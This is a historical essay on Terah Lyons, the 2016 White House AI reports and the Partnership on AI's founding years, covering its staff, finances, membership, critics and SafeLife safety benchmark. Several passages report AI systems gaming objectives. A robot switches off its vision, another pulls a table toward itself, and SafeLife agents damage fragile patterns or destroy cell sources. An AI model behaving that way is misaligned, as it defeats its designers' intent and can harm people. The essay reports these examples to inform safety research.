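# Terah Lyons and the founding years of the Partnership on AI, 2017–2020

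## From the White House AI reports to the Partnership on AI, 2015–2017

Terah Lyons, a technology policy specialist, became the first executive director of the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2017. PAI, whose full name is the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, is a nonprofit that studies AI and recommends good practice to the people who build and use it. Large technology companies founded it, and civil society groups and universities then joined as members. Lyons came from the Obama White House, where she had worked on a set of 2016 reports about AI policy, and led PAI for its first three years of staffed operation.

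The post mattered because the founders, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, were rivals in building AI who had promised to work out good practice together and to involve outsiders. By the autumn of 2017 they had written down goals and principles. The first director had to turn those into a working organisation and win over groups that had little reason to trust the companies.

### PAI before Lyons

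The six companies announced PAI in September 2016, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, an AI laboratory Google had bought in 2014, as interim co-chairs. Apple joined in January 2017, and later accounts differ on whether it was a founder. The Partnership on AI's *About Us* page includes Apple among the six companies whose researchers established PAI in late 2016, counting DeepMind and Google as one. Xconomy's October 2017 news story *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director* does not include Apple among the founding members.

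PAI's founders, not Lyons, set its goals, Tenets and Thematic Pillars. The four goals were to develop and share best practices, to advance public understanding of AI, to provide an open platform for discussion, and to encourage socially beneficial uses of the technology. The first goal covered topics from fairness and privacy to the "containment, safety, and robustness" of AI systems, so PAI's remit included safety before it had any staff to work on it. The eight Tenets are general commitments that all members say they share, and the first is to try to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible. Lyons told a House subcommittee in April 2018 that PAI's formation rested on these goals and Tenets, and that the Pillars, its six subject areas, grew out of them (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018).

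In the same testimony, Lyons described PAI as a multistakeholder body "from the outset", meaning one in which companies, civil society groups and academic institutions share membership and governance. It may have been designed that way, but by its own account it became one in practice only in 2017, when six board members from not-for-profit organisations joined the company representatives.

The launch drew support from both academics who worried about AI and academics who were keen on it. Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, said a few large corporations were the powerhouses of AI development and called PAI a welcome step towards using the technology wisely. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, was encouraged that industry was taking the initiative. PAI chose these endorsements for its own website, so they don't show what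 critics thought.

### Lyons at the White House

Before entering government, Lyons worked at the Harvard Kennedy School's Center for Public Leadership and then held a fellowship in Cape Town from Harvard's engineering school, according to the Skoll Foundation's short biography, *Terah Lyons*. According to Wikipedia's article *Terah Lyons*, she joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, in 2015 and the team of Megan Smith, the US Chief Technology Officer, in 2016. Her title there was policy adviser.

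Mozilla's *Increasing Momentum Around Tech Policy*, a post from the following year, gives the fullest description of the job. Lyons led a portfolio on AI, robotics and intelligent transport. She oversaw robotics policy, led the White House's work on bringing civil and commercial drones into US airspace, and advised on federal policy for automated vehicles.

AI policy already had some legal force for drones and cars. In August 2016, a new federal rule allowed widespread non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds, but only in daylight, at or below 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. In September, the Department of Transportation issued a 15-point safety assessment for makers of highly automated vehicles. It is unclear how much Lyons shaped either text, but this regulatory work was going on around her while the White House turned to AI in general.

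### How the initiative gathered evidence

On 3 May 2016 the White House announced a series of public workshops and a new interagency group, which became the Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative. Bender (2016) summarised the announcement the next day in *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group*. The announcement cited hopes for AI in healthcare, education and transport, and worries about job losses and the difficulty of predicting and controlling AI.

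Between late May and early July, OSTP co-hosted five workshops on law and governance (Seattle), social good (Washington), emerging topics (Palo Alto), technology, safety and control (Pittsburgh), and social and economic impacts (New York). More than 2,000 people attended in person. In June the office published a *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and received 161 responses from individuals, researchers, nonprofits and companies. Lyons and Ed Felten, Smith's deputy, released the responses in a joint post in September (Felten and Lyons, 2016). The commenters broadly agreed that general regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that point, and that agencies should adapt existing rules instead.

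The Pittsburgh workshop was the most relevant to safety. Its speakers included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He was first author of a new paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five ways a system can go wrong while pursuing the goal its designers gave it. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. Another might learn habits on a factory floor that are dangerous in an office. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued at the same workshop that extensive testing was the only option because AI algorithms were so opaque. This meant listing the bad outcomes, then building specialised tests to rule each one out.

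### What the October report recommended

The main report was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 12 October 2016. The executive branch uses the council to coordinate science policy across agencies, and the council's new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence developed the text.

The report makes more than twenty recommendations, most of them modest. Agencies that use AI in consequential decisions about individuals should check that the systems work and are fair. Universities should teach ethics and safety as part of AI courses. AI researchers and safety professionals should build a mature field of AI safety engineering, borrowing from the engineering of aircraft, bridges and power plants. The Department of Transportation should get industry to share more safety data, since commercial aviation had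 ways to share incident reports and the car industry had nothing comparable. The subcommittee reasoned that because fatal crashes happen only about once every 100 million vehicle miles, a machine-learning system has to handle a great many unusual cases correctly to match human drivers. Without shared records of near misses, each developer would have to test for longer to show that its system does.

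### General AI and long-term risk

The October report defines general AI as a notional future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". The council's Committee on Technology agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". OSTP director John Holdren and Smith wrote in their covering letter that machines with broad human-level intelligence were "very unlikely" within 20 years.

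The passage on risk discusses an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems until people can no longer understand or control them, and acknowledges that the worst version ends in human extinction. The committee judged that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The committee considered it prudent to pay "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but did not want it to be the main driver of policy.

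This position is more careful than a flat dismissal, but it has two weaknesses. It depends mostly on the claim that the policies coincide, yet the passage doesn't compare what a worried government and an unworried one would do. The forecast of "very unlikely" within 20 years is also hard to reconcile with a survey the subcommittee cited elsewhere in the document. Half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of human-level general AI by 2040, then 24 years away, at 50 percent or more, though the subcommittee reasonably called those predictions highly uncertain.

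As a hedge, the recommendations called for the subcommittee to watch for milestones that might signal the approach of general AI and report on them to senior officials. Industry was to tell the government if any looked close. One suggested milestone was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. The example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. A single language model now handles all of these tasks routinely. The subcommittee also warned that monitoring would get harder if competition pushed commercial laboratories towards secrecy.

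### The other two reports

The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) came out alongside the October report and covers federally funded AI research. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research of this kind in 2015. The plan's seven strategies include long-term investment in areas that industry is likely to neglect, research on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI, shared datasets, and work to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure before they come into wide use. Its two recommendations are to create a framework for carrying out the plan and to study the research workforce.

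The third report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed on 20 December, a month before the change of president. In it, staff from five White House offices examined how automation would affect jobs. Researchers' estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent. For comparison, the staff noted that about 6 percent of US jobs already disappear every three months as businesses shrink or close, while slightly more appear elsewhere. They expected the losses from automation to fall mainly on lower-paid and less-educated workers. They proposed three strategies: invest in AI, educate and train people for future jobs, and support workers through the transition with measures such as stronger unemployment insurance.

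In their first covering letter, Holdren and Smith called human-level machines within 20 years "very unlikely". In their December letter, they changed this to "unlikely" without explaining why.

### How much of this was Lyons's work

Descriptions of Lyons's role vary, and the most recent is the strongest. The Partnership on AI wrote in its 2017 announcement of her appointment that she "co-directed" the initiative and "helped lead" the series of reports. Mozilla used the phrase "helped establish and direct" that year. Stanford HAI's profile, *Terah Lyons*, credits her with having "led policy on AI and emerging technologies". A 2025 speaker biography for MIT Technology Review says she "directed the first country-level AI policy strategy" for the US government.

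The 2016 documents fit the earlier wording better. In the October report, the National Science and Technology Council named Felten and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology as co-chairs of the subcommittee and listed Lyons as executive secretary. Felten was also her senior at OSTP. Felten and Lyons shared the byline on the September post about the public comments and, as MeriTalk reported, on the White House post that launched the October reports. They appear to have worked closely on the public side of the initiative, with Lyons as the junior partner.

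Her connection to the other two reports is looser. A separate task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity wrote the research plan. Lyons was not on it, although the subcommittee she served had commissioned the plan. She was also not among the five senior officials who signed the December report. Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* (2017), an interview with Lyons, introduces her as a co-author of the December report, and she used "we" when describing how it came about. She called the first report "an interagency effort".

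So "co-directed" and "helped lead" look accurate, but "directed" alone seems to overstate Lyons's role. The 2016 documents don't show who drafted which chapter. The judgement that long-term risk should have little effect on policy is formally that of the Committee on Technology, and it would be a mistake to read it as Lyons's personal view.

### From Mozilla to PAI

Lyons left government in March 2017. That month she told Nextgov that the December report was meant as "a sort of layup" for the incoming administration, but that she doubted the new team would act on it. President Trump had not yet appointed a director of OSTP, a chief technology officer or a chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. Asked whether the private sector could step in, she pointed to companies that retrain their own workers but did not mention PAI. She said that universities as well as businesses should think critically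 about how automation might affect more of the country.

On 8 June Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, launched a fellowship for people with experience of government and internet policy. Lyons was in the first group of fellows, who were to work independently for a year. Her project was on the international governance of AI, in particular how countries might coordinate it. PAI hired her about four months into the fellowship.

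PAI announced Lyons's appointment on 17 October 2017, in the same statement that welcomed 21 new Partners, its term for member organisations. PAI set out three immediate tasks for the organisation under her leadership: creating a steering committee of advisers from different sectors, setting priorities within each Thematic Pillar, and establishing working groups to study and formulate best practices. None of these tasks involved checking whether member companies kept to the Tenets they had signed up to.

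In a post published that day, which Xconomy quoted at length, Lyons wrote that people now considered dramatic effects from AI inevitable, but that their form was still unclear. Her examples were medical diagnosis, car insurance premiums, and risk scores in criminal justice. She wrote that the ability to measure how such systems affect people was "still immature". The following week, PAI's board and representatives of its Partners met in Berlin to start work.

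## Building the organisation: staff, programme and partners, 2017–2020

Lyons was PAI's first hire, according to a 2019 VentureBeat interview with her. She was also the only person whose pay PAI reported in its 2017 tax filing, which appears in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. In 2020 PAI had a payroll of $5.1 million, more than 100 member organisations and several published studies. Critics, including some of its own members, doubted that it had changed how the companies behaved.

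### Staff and money

The Partnership on AI began recruiting in late January 2018 for a chief operating officer, a director of research, a director of partnerships and a programme associate (Partnership on AI, 2018). In July it added a director of policy and a head of communications, both to report to Lyons, and was still looking for a chief operating officer and programme associates.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) took most of a year to fill its senior positions. Julia Rhodes Davis became director of partnerships in August, according to a dated list of posts by PAI. Peter Eckersley followed in September as the first director of research. He came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, where he had led the team behind security projects such as Let's Encrypt. His interests included how to translate ethical and safety concerns into mathematical constraints. In November,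 PAI named Samir Goswami, who had run a crisis programme at Amnesty International USA, as chief operating officer. Lisa Dyer had arrived by April 2019 and appears in the 2020 tax filing as director of policy. PAI seems to have filled the communications position at a lower rank, since its press contact from 2019 was Peter Lo, a senior communications manager.

The tax filings show how far the money ran ahead of the staff. All figures are in millions of dollars.

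| Year | Revenue | Spending | Pay | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | 0.03 (Lyons only) | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | 0.87 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | 4.01 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | 5.09 | 12.02 |

At the end of 2018 PAI held more than four times what it had spent that year. It drew on those reserves to cover deficits totalling about $1.9 million over 2019 and 2020. ProPublica's summaries give no headcount, but spending on pay, the best guide to staff growth, rose almost sixfold between 2018 and 2020. Partnership on AI's *2020 Return for PARTAI Open to Public Inspection* (2023) attributes $5.3 million of its 2020 spending, or 63 percent, to programmes.

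### Tenets, Pillars and working groups

Lyons inherited the programme these people came to run. Partnership on AI's *Tenets* bind members only loosely, since members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" them. Some are general, such as a commitment to open research and a culture of cooperation among AI scientists. Under the more demanding ones, members accept that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders and that people should be able to understand how AI systems work. They also promise to oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights, a commitment that became awkward when members disagreed about facial recognition.

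In December 2020, Lyons and Horvitz announced in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* that she would leave PAI, and Horvitz singled out five areas of work from her time there. Comparing that list with the six Thematic Pillars, which Lyons also inherited, gives a rough idea of where the effort had gone.

| Thematic Pillar | Subject | Place in the December 2020 list |
| --- | --- | --- |
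| AI, Labor, and the Economy | Lost and new jobs, and how to share the gains | Listed |
| Safety-Critical AI | AI used where failure can cost lives | Listed |
| Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI | Bias in data and design, and explanations of AI decisions | Listed, with the documentation project ABOUT ML as a separate area |
| Collaborations Between Humans and AI Systems | AI that assists people such as doctors and drivers | Not listed |
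| Social and Societal Influences of AI | Privacy, democracy, manipulation and human rights | Not listed, though the new area of AI and Media Integrity covers part of it |
| AI and Social Good | Uses in education, housing, public health and sustainability | Not listed |

Horvitz was naming the efforts that most excited him, so a Pillar's absence from his list doesn't prove that PAI had dropped it. For instance, PAI published a framework and case studies on human-AI collaboration in 2019. But the three Pillars he listed were the first three to get working groups, and the two additions are narrower than any Pillar. ABOUT ML is a single project, and media integrity is mostly about manipulated and synthetic media.

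The idea of working groups also predated Lyons. Digital Watch's *Partnership on AI expands and launches initiatives focused on AI challenges* lists them among PAI's plans when UNICEF and Human Rights Watch joined, before her appointment. Her contribution was to get them running. By April 2018, when most senior posts were still vacant, three groups existed, with more than 120 representatives from Partner organisations.

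A group started when Partners opted in to work on a Pillar. Two co-chairs led it, one from a for-profit Partner and one from a not-for-profit. The Partnership on AI (PAI) oversaw the choice of projects, supplied administrators and project managers, and paid for research or did it in-house where necessary. Partners could suggest changes to a text or write parts of it themselves, under the rule that they "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". PAI then published the result as its own, with a notice that the text did not represent any particular member's view.

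That arrangement gave PAI's staff a good deal of power, since they helped choose projects and decide the final wording. It made it harder for one company to block a conclusion, and it also made it impossible for outsiders to tell which members had argued for what.

### Who belonged, and who governed

PAI had 53 Partners when Lyons's appointment became public in October 2017, made up of 32 existing members and 21 new ones, including Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and the chip maker NVIDIA. A year later it had over 70, according to AI Business' *Baidu Becomes First Chinese Member Of Global AI Ethics Group* (2018). In November 2018 it admitted a group that included the BBC, the New York Times and Samsung (Partnership on AI, 2018), and by April 2019 it counted more than 80 Partners.

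The membership counts for the rest of 2019 conflict. Wired UK reported 89 members from 13 countries as of September. VentureBeat had already reported "more than 100" in its interview, published before PAI's September meeting. PAI reported more than 90 in a comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology that Lyons mentioned in that interview. PAI announced more Partners in late September, and it reported in its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2021) that membership had passed 100 in 2019. Membership was most likely around 90 in the summer and passed 100 in the autumn or winter, so VentureBeat's figure was probably a little early.

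Companies and not-for-profit organisations had equal numbers of seats on the board. The Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018) explained that each founding company, among which it counted Apple, appointed one director for a limited term. The other directors came from bodies such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the MacArthur Foundation. If the board decided by simple majority, neither side could outvote the other, but either could block a decision by voting together. The balance was less even than it looks, because six companies had a seat each while dozens of nonprofits shared the other half.

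The tax filings raise a small doubt about whether PAI always kept to the split. ProPublica's list of directors for 2017 has six from each side, but the 2018 list has six from the companies and only three others. The lists don't reliably show who served when (the 2017 one includes two people who joined in November 2018), so the gap could reflect vacancies or untidy paperwork.

Equal seats are of limited use to groups that can't afford to send anyone. Lyons told Congress in 2018 that PAI was developing a programme to support civil society organisations, whose staff often took part as volunteers. In 2019 she told VentureBeat that PAI couldn't expect such groups to take part without compensation and other help. How much they received is hard to establish. PAI's 2020 return lists $222,868 in grants under programme spending, less than 3 percent of all spending that year, but support could also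 have taken other forms, such as paid travel.

PAI had less success in keeping a Chinese member. The search company Baidu joined in October 2018 as its first member from China (Partnership on AI, 2018) and left in 2020. IndiaAI described the exit in the context of growing tension between the United States and China, but Baidu gave a financial reason and said it was discussing whether to renew. Wired UK was probably wrong to mention "several Chinese companies" among the Partners in 2019, since IndiaAI described Baidu as the only Chinese member and *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* said its exit left the project with no Chinese presence.

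### The risk-assessment study

On 26 April 2019, PAI released its most pointed publication of these years, a report on the tools that US courts use to help decide whether to detain defendants before trial. These tools use statistics on past cases to score a defendant, typically on the chance that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. PAI undertook the study because of California's Senate Bill 10, which would have ended cash bail and required courts to use these tools instead. PAI's staff wrote the report with its fairness working group, and 30 to 40 Partners contributed suggestions or text.

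PAI sorted the problems into three groups in its press release for the study, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019). The first was the accuracy, bias and validity of the tools, which people wrongly take to be neutral because they rest on data. The second was how people use the tools, since judges and lawyers need to understand how a tool reaches its prediction. The third was governance, meaning who answers for the decision to buy a tool and for how it works.

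PAI used these to draw up ten requirements for responsible use, which it called "largely unfulfilled". They include choosing the right thing to predict, correcting for bias in the data and the predictions, training users, keeping records so that others can reproduce a result, and evaluating the tool once it is in use. PAI recommended that policymakers either avoid the tools altogether in decisions to incarcerate or find ways to meet the requirements through future standards. It reported that an "overwhelming majority" of the experts it consulted thought current tools were not ready for such decisions.

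That either-or meant opponents could read the requirements as a reason to stop, and supporters as a specification for better tools. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit critical of the tools, said that to its knowledge no US jurisdiction came close to meeting all ten requirements. Four days later Arnold Ventures, a leading backer of pretrial risk assessment, agreed with the same list in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). PAI also had no means of enforcing the requirements.

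PAI was blunter in 2020, when it published a paper arguing that the federal Bureau of Prisons should not use PATTERN, a tool the bureau was using to help decide which prisoners to release early during the pandemic.

### ABOUT ML and other work

The Partnership on AI (2019) launched ABOUT ML (Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles) the day before the risk-assessment study appeared. The project aimed to create a common way of documenting machine-learning systems, including what data a system learned from, what its makers built it to do and how well it performs. Researchers at IBM, Microsoft and Google had each proposed different formats. With a shared format, buyers and regulators could compare systems from different companies, and teams would have to think about these questions while they were still building. Raji (2019), in *ABOUT ML*,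 pointed to laws and government purchasing rules that were already pushing towards a standard documentation practice.

Through ABOUT ML, PAI meant to develop the standard in successive drafts. It opened a "draft zero" to public comment in 2019 and planned to spend October to December of that year gathering views from groups that such consultations usually miss, using a method from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab. By the end of 2020, PAI had collected examples of documentation from systems in use and started a study of how to include more people in AI development. It published its reference document in 2021, after Lyons had left, so companies did not have a finished standard to adopt during her tenure.

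PAI published case studies of AI in the workplace and a framework for workers' wellbeing. It also brought technology platforms and news organisations together to address manipulated images and video, and oversaw a contest to build software that detects deepfakes.

### Ethics washing and slow results

"Ethics washing" is the charge that a company uses ethics projects to look responsible without changing what it does. VentureBeat put this charge to Lyons in 2019, along with the complaint that PAI had not done much for such a powerful group. Lyons accepted that people might see PAI as "a fig leaf for industry", but said its work spoke for itself. She said that AI researchers, not corporate communications departments, had founded PAI, and that companies couldn't veto work for making them look bad. On the slow start, she said that six fierce competitors had needed time to agree terms and that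 PAI had "barely been operational for a year".

The reply about time is well supported. PAI had only just acquired a staff when VentureBeat found it disappointing. Its first director of research had been in post for less than a year, and PAI spent less than $1 million on pay in 2018. Lyons could still have been criticised for hiring slowly with so much money in the bank.

Rodrigo Ochigame had been a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which belonged to PAI. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Ochigame wrote that in November 2018 PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement to California's Judicial Council about Senate Bill 10, telling them there was "room to impact this legislation". Seven months earlier, Lyons had told Congress that PAI was not a lobbying organisation. Ochigame conceded that the work might not legally count as lobbying, but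 still considered it an attempt to influence legislation.

Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft because it treated bias in risk scores as a technical fault that better data could fix. Their research had led them to oppose the tools outright. Arrest and conviction records reflect the behaviour of police and courts as well as defendants, so a tool trained on them can reproduce past discrimination in scores that appear neutral. The four urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to leave PAI. Ito stayed, but complained in a private message that PAI would "water down stuff we try to say" about such algorithms. One colleague wrote that no nonprofit had any power in PAI.

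Some of this is overstated. The ACLU had a director on the board, so nonprofits had at least formal power. Ochigame also presents the final text as a "meek concession", quoting its line that many experts think nobody should be detained on a score alone. He omits that PAI offered policymakers the option of not using the tools at all. The published study was tougher than the draft he describes, which suggests the objections had some effect. The article includes no comment from PAI, which does not appear to have responded publicly.

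Ochigame's best point is that none of the big companies in PAI sold pretrial risk tools, so they could criticise these tools without hurting their own sales. But Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known vendors of facial recognition, and on that subject PAI produced an educational resource and took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. VentureBeat (2020) reported Lyons's explanation that PAI judged case by case where it could have the most impact and would not always be best placed to take a stance.

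This doesn't show that a company vetoed anything. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members, had led or supported bans on facial recognition, so PAI would have struggled to find a common position in any case. But disagreement among members is enough to keep an organisation that looks for consensus quiet about their products, even without a veto. Lyons's statement may well have been accurate, but it didn't resolve the main worry.

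Facial recognition was also one of the reasons Access Now, an international digital rights group, gave for resigning in October 2020. When it joined about a year earlier, it had said that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI. It had not found that PAI "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or got them to consult civil society systematically. It wanted an outright ban on technologies that enable mass surveillance and recognised that PAI would not support one.

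The demand for a ban was a policy disagreement that any body with such mixed membership would have struggled to resolve. The complaint about company behaviour is more serious, because changing that behaviour was the reason for including the companies. Lyons answered that changing industry practice takes time, that PAI had been running programmes for only two years, and that member companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement. She gave the example of companies such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in the deepfake detection contest. She also cited PAI's work on fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies it had influenced.

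That reply is weak, because joining a research contest does not change how a company builds or sells its products, and nobody outside PAI could check the unnamed cases. PAI's habit of not naming contributors may have helped members speak frankly, but it left Lyons without the evidence she needed.

Better examples came later. *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership on AI's timeline for its tenth anniversary, traces an industry coalition on labelling the origin of digital media to conversations at PAI's 2019 members' meeting. It also records that in 2022 Google DeepMind adopted PAI's recommendations on the treatment of data workers. Both claims are PAI's own, but specific enough to check. They lend more support to Lyons's argument that results would take years than to her claim that the companies were already changing in 2020.

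## Safety-critical AI and Lyons's public views on risk and regulation, 2018–2020

Safety was part of PAI's programme from the start, but in 2018 the term mostly referred to the use of AI in areas such as healthcare and transport. In her written testimony to Congress that April, Lyons described the Safety-Critical AI Pillar as covering such areas, where PAI hoped that AI could prevent thousands of needless deaths. She wrote that systems that replaced or supplemented human decisions had to be safe, trustworthy and "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect.

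That last condition goes beyond ordinary engineering. Researchers who worry about advanced AI use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue what people actually want. PAI's founding goals also mentioned "containment", or keeping a system within limits, and one of the Tenets committed members to AI that "operates within secure constraints". Some members had a direct interest in these problems. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, had a seat on the board. VentureBeat named the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, as a member in 2019. However, the 2018 testimony describes no project on advanced systems.

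By December 2020 the emphasis had changed. In his joint statement with Lyons, Horvitz called the programme a "norms-focused social and technical approach" to safe AI and gave two examples, neither specific to medicine or transport: a database of AI failures and work on responsible publication.

### The April 2018 hearing

Lyons gave her fullest public account of AI policy on 18 April 2018, before a House subcommittee chaired by Will Hurd of Texas. The transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018), also includes testimony from Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association, Jack Clark of OpenAI, and Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity researcher at Harvard.

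Hurd asked whether bias could get into a system only through biased data. Lyons said that it also enters through the algorithms, which reflect who builds them, and shows up in the outcomes, when a system harms at-risk communities that had no part in developing it.

Asked for the rules of ethical AI, Lyons pointed to PAI's Tenets, which she said governed members' behaviour "at a very broad level". PAI had no procedures for applying them, and one of its central projects was to work out how developers could do so.

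Hurd also asked whether the authorities should be allowed to use "pre-crime" tools, which predict whether someone will offend. Lyons replied that PAI had not yet formed a position, but that any discussion had to consider the communities affected. PAI took a position a year later, in its risk-assessment study. Buchanan answered more bluntly. He repeated a description of machine learning as "money laundering for bias", because a computer's output looks impartial, and said that sentencing people with secret commercial systems should cause extreme concern. Clark urged caution, describing a robot that OpenAI had trained to reach for a water bottle but that learned to pull the table towards itself instead. The robot had met its objective in a way nobody wanted, and Clark worried that a court could not easily notice a similar failure.

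### Where Clark and Buchanan differed from Lyons

Clark's views on norms were close to Lyons's. He thought existing regulatory tools were insufficient, and that export controls would not work on a technology that runs on consumer hardware and relies on widely taught mathematics. He instead wanted shared expectations, including norms for publication and safety research. But he wanted the government to measure AI's progress too, through competitions and a "measurement moonshot", so that officials would have early warning of a dangerous capability. Lyons asked for more exchange between technologists and lawmakers and offered PAI's help, but made no comparable request for the government to build its own capacity to measure AI.

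Buchanan gave the most direct warning about safety. He said the problem was subtler than the Terminator films suggest but that "the risk is still quite severe", and that research had addressed very little of the problem.

Buchanan and Lyons differed most clearly over legal liability. Representative Darrell Issa asked whether companies that followed best practices should get a safe harbour, or protection from some lawsuits. Lyons had no comment on safe harbours as such, but said that developing best practices was important and was why PAI existed. Buchanan supported safe harbours only if the practices really protected people. He feared that everyone would agree on practices that were nowhere near the best "and we think our work is done".

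One serious objection to PAI's method is that weak practices could be worse than none if a law shielded companies that followed practices they had helped to write. Such practices would remove the threat of a lawsuit and put little in its place. Lyons did not endorse such a law, but she also didn't explain how PAI would tell a good practice from one that its members merely found easy to accept.

In September, the subcommittee issued its own conclusions in *Rise of the Machines*, in which Hurd and Kelly (2018) recommended that the government first check whether existing rules covered a given risk. They wanted a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products before any new regulation. This is close to Clark's view of measurement, but it makes measurement a precondition, so slow progress on standards would also delay regulation. Hurd and Kelly urged the Trump administration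 to build on the 2016 White House reports, and mentioned PAI as one of the groups working on bias.

### "Probably decades"

Hurd also asked Lyons what AI's next technical milestone would be. She named systems that could handle more general tasks than the narrow AI of the day. He asked whether that was nine months or 20 years away. Lyons said that PAI had no view and that its members disagreed, but she personally thought it was "years and years away" and "probably decades". When Hurd asked what was preventing it, she said she was not the best person on the panel to answer.

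The estimate was in line with the 2016 White House reports, but it now looks too long. Taken literally, the milestone arrived within a few years, when single language models began to translate, write code and answer questions on most subjects. If she meant human-level AI, the forecasts of late 2026 are also much shorter. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal's "'It's Soon'" reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. In November, Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" reported a provisional estimate by Legg, another DeepMind founder, whose term "minimal AGI" suggests a somewhat lower bar. If either man is right, general AI will arrive roughly ten years after the hearing.

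Lyons made clear that this date was a personal guess, and few policy specialists in 2018 would have given a much earlier one. Her guess matters less than what PAI did in the meantime about systems that might be hard to control.

### SafeLife

PAI's own researchers gave the most technical answer. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) presented a test environment for measuring side effects in reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Side effects are the damage an agent does to things its reward doesn't cover, and they had been one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

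A SafeLife level is a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and every other cell stays as it is. Even a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent moves around the grid adding and removing living cells. It earns three points for each new cell in a blue goal area and one for each unwanted red cell it removes.

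The level also contains fragile green patterns that earn the agent nothing. The test is whether the agent leaves them alone without being told to. Training it with a specific penalty for touching green cells would be cheating, because in the real world nobody can list every side effect in advance.

SafeLife scores the damage by comparing the grid the agent has played on with a copy of the same level in which the agent did nothing. Some levels contain random elements, so comparing two single snapshots would count chance differences as damage. SafeLife therefore samples 1,000 successive states of each copy from the end of the agent's run and works out how often each square holds each type of cell. It then calculates the "earth mover's distance" between the two sets of frequencies, which is the least effort needed to turn one into the other by shifting cells. Moving a cell by *d* squares counts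 as tanh(*d*/5), so one square counts as about 0.2 and ten squares as about 0.96, while creating or destroying a cell counts as 1. On a level without random elements, a perfectly safe agent scores zero.

Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents with no safety incentive. The agents became competent within two million steps. Side effects fell by 30 to 50 percent early on, as the agents learned to focus on their goals. After that, greater skill did not make them safer, because the quickest route often ran through something fragile.

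The researchers then added a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On static levels, a moderate penalty gave a reasonable trade-off between performance and safety, though safety was still "quite poor", and with larger penalties the agents tended to do nothing. On levels with random elements, the penalty backfired because it also applied to natural changes, so an agent would destroy the source of new cells rather than let them grow.

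Other ways of defining "no effect" have their own problems. If an agent's effects are measured against what would happen if it stopped acting now, an agent driving a car might calculate that the least disruptive choice is to stop steering.

SafeLife was useful as a benchmark, and Wainwright and Eckersley did not present it as a solution. Outside researchers soon began using it. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used it to test a method that trains an agent to preserve its ability to pursue an auxiliary goal. The method had previously been tested only on toy problems. Horvitz did not mention SafeLife in his December 2020 summary, which suggests that PAI's leadership valued it less than the work on norms.

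### When to publish dangerous research

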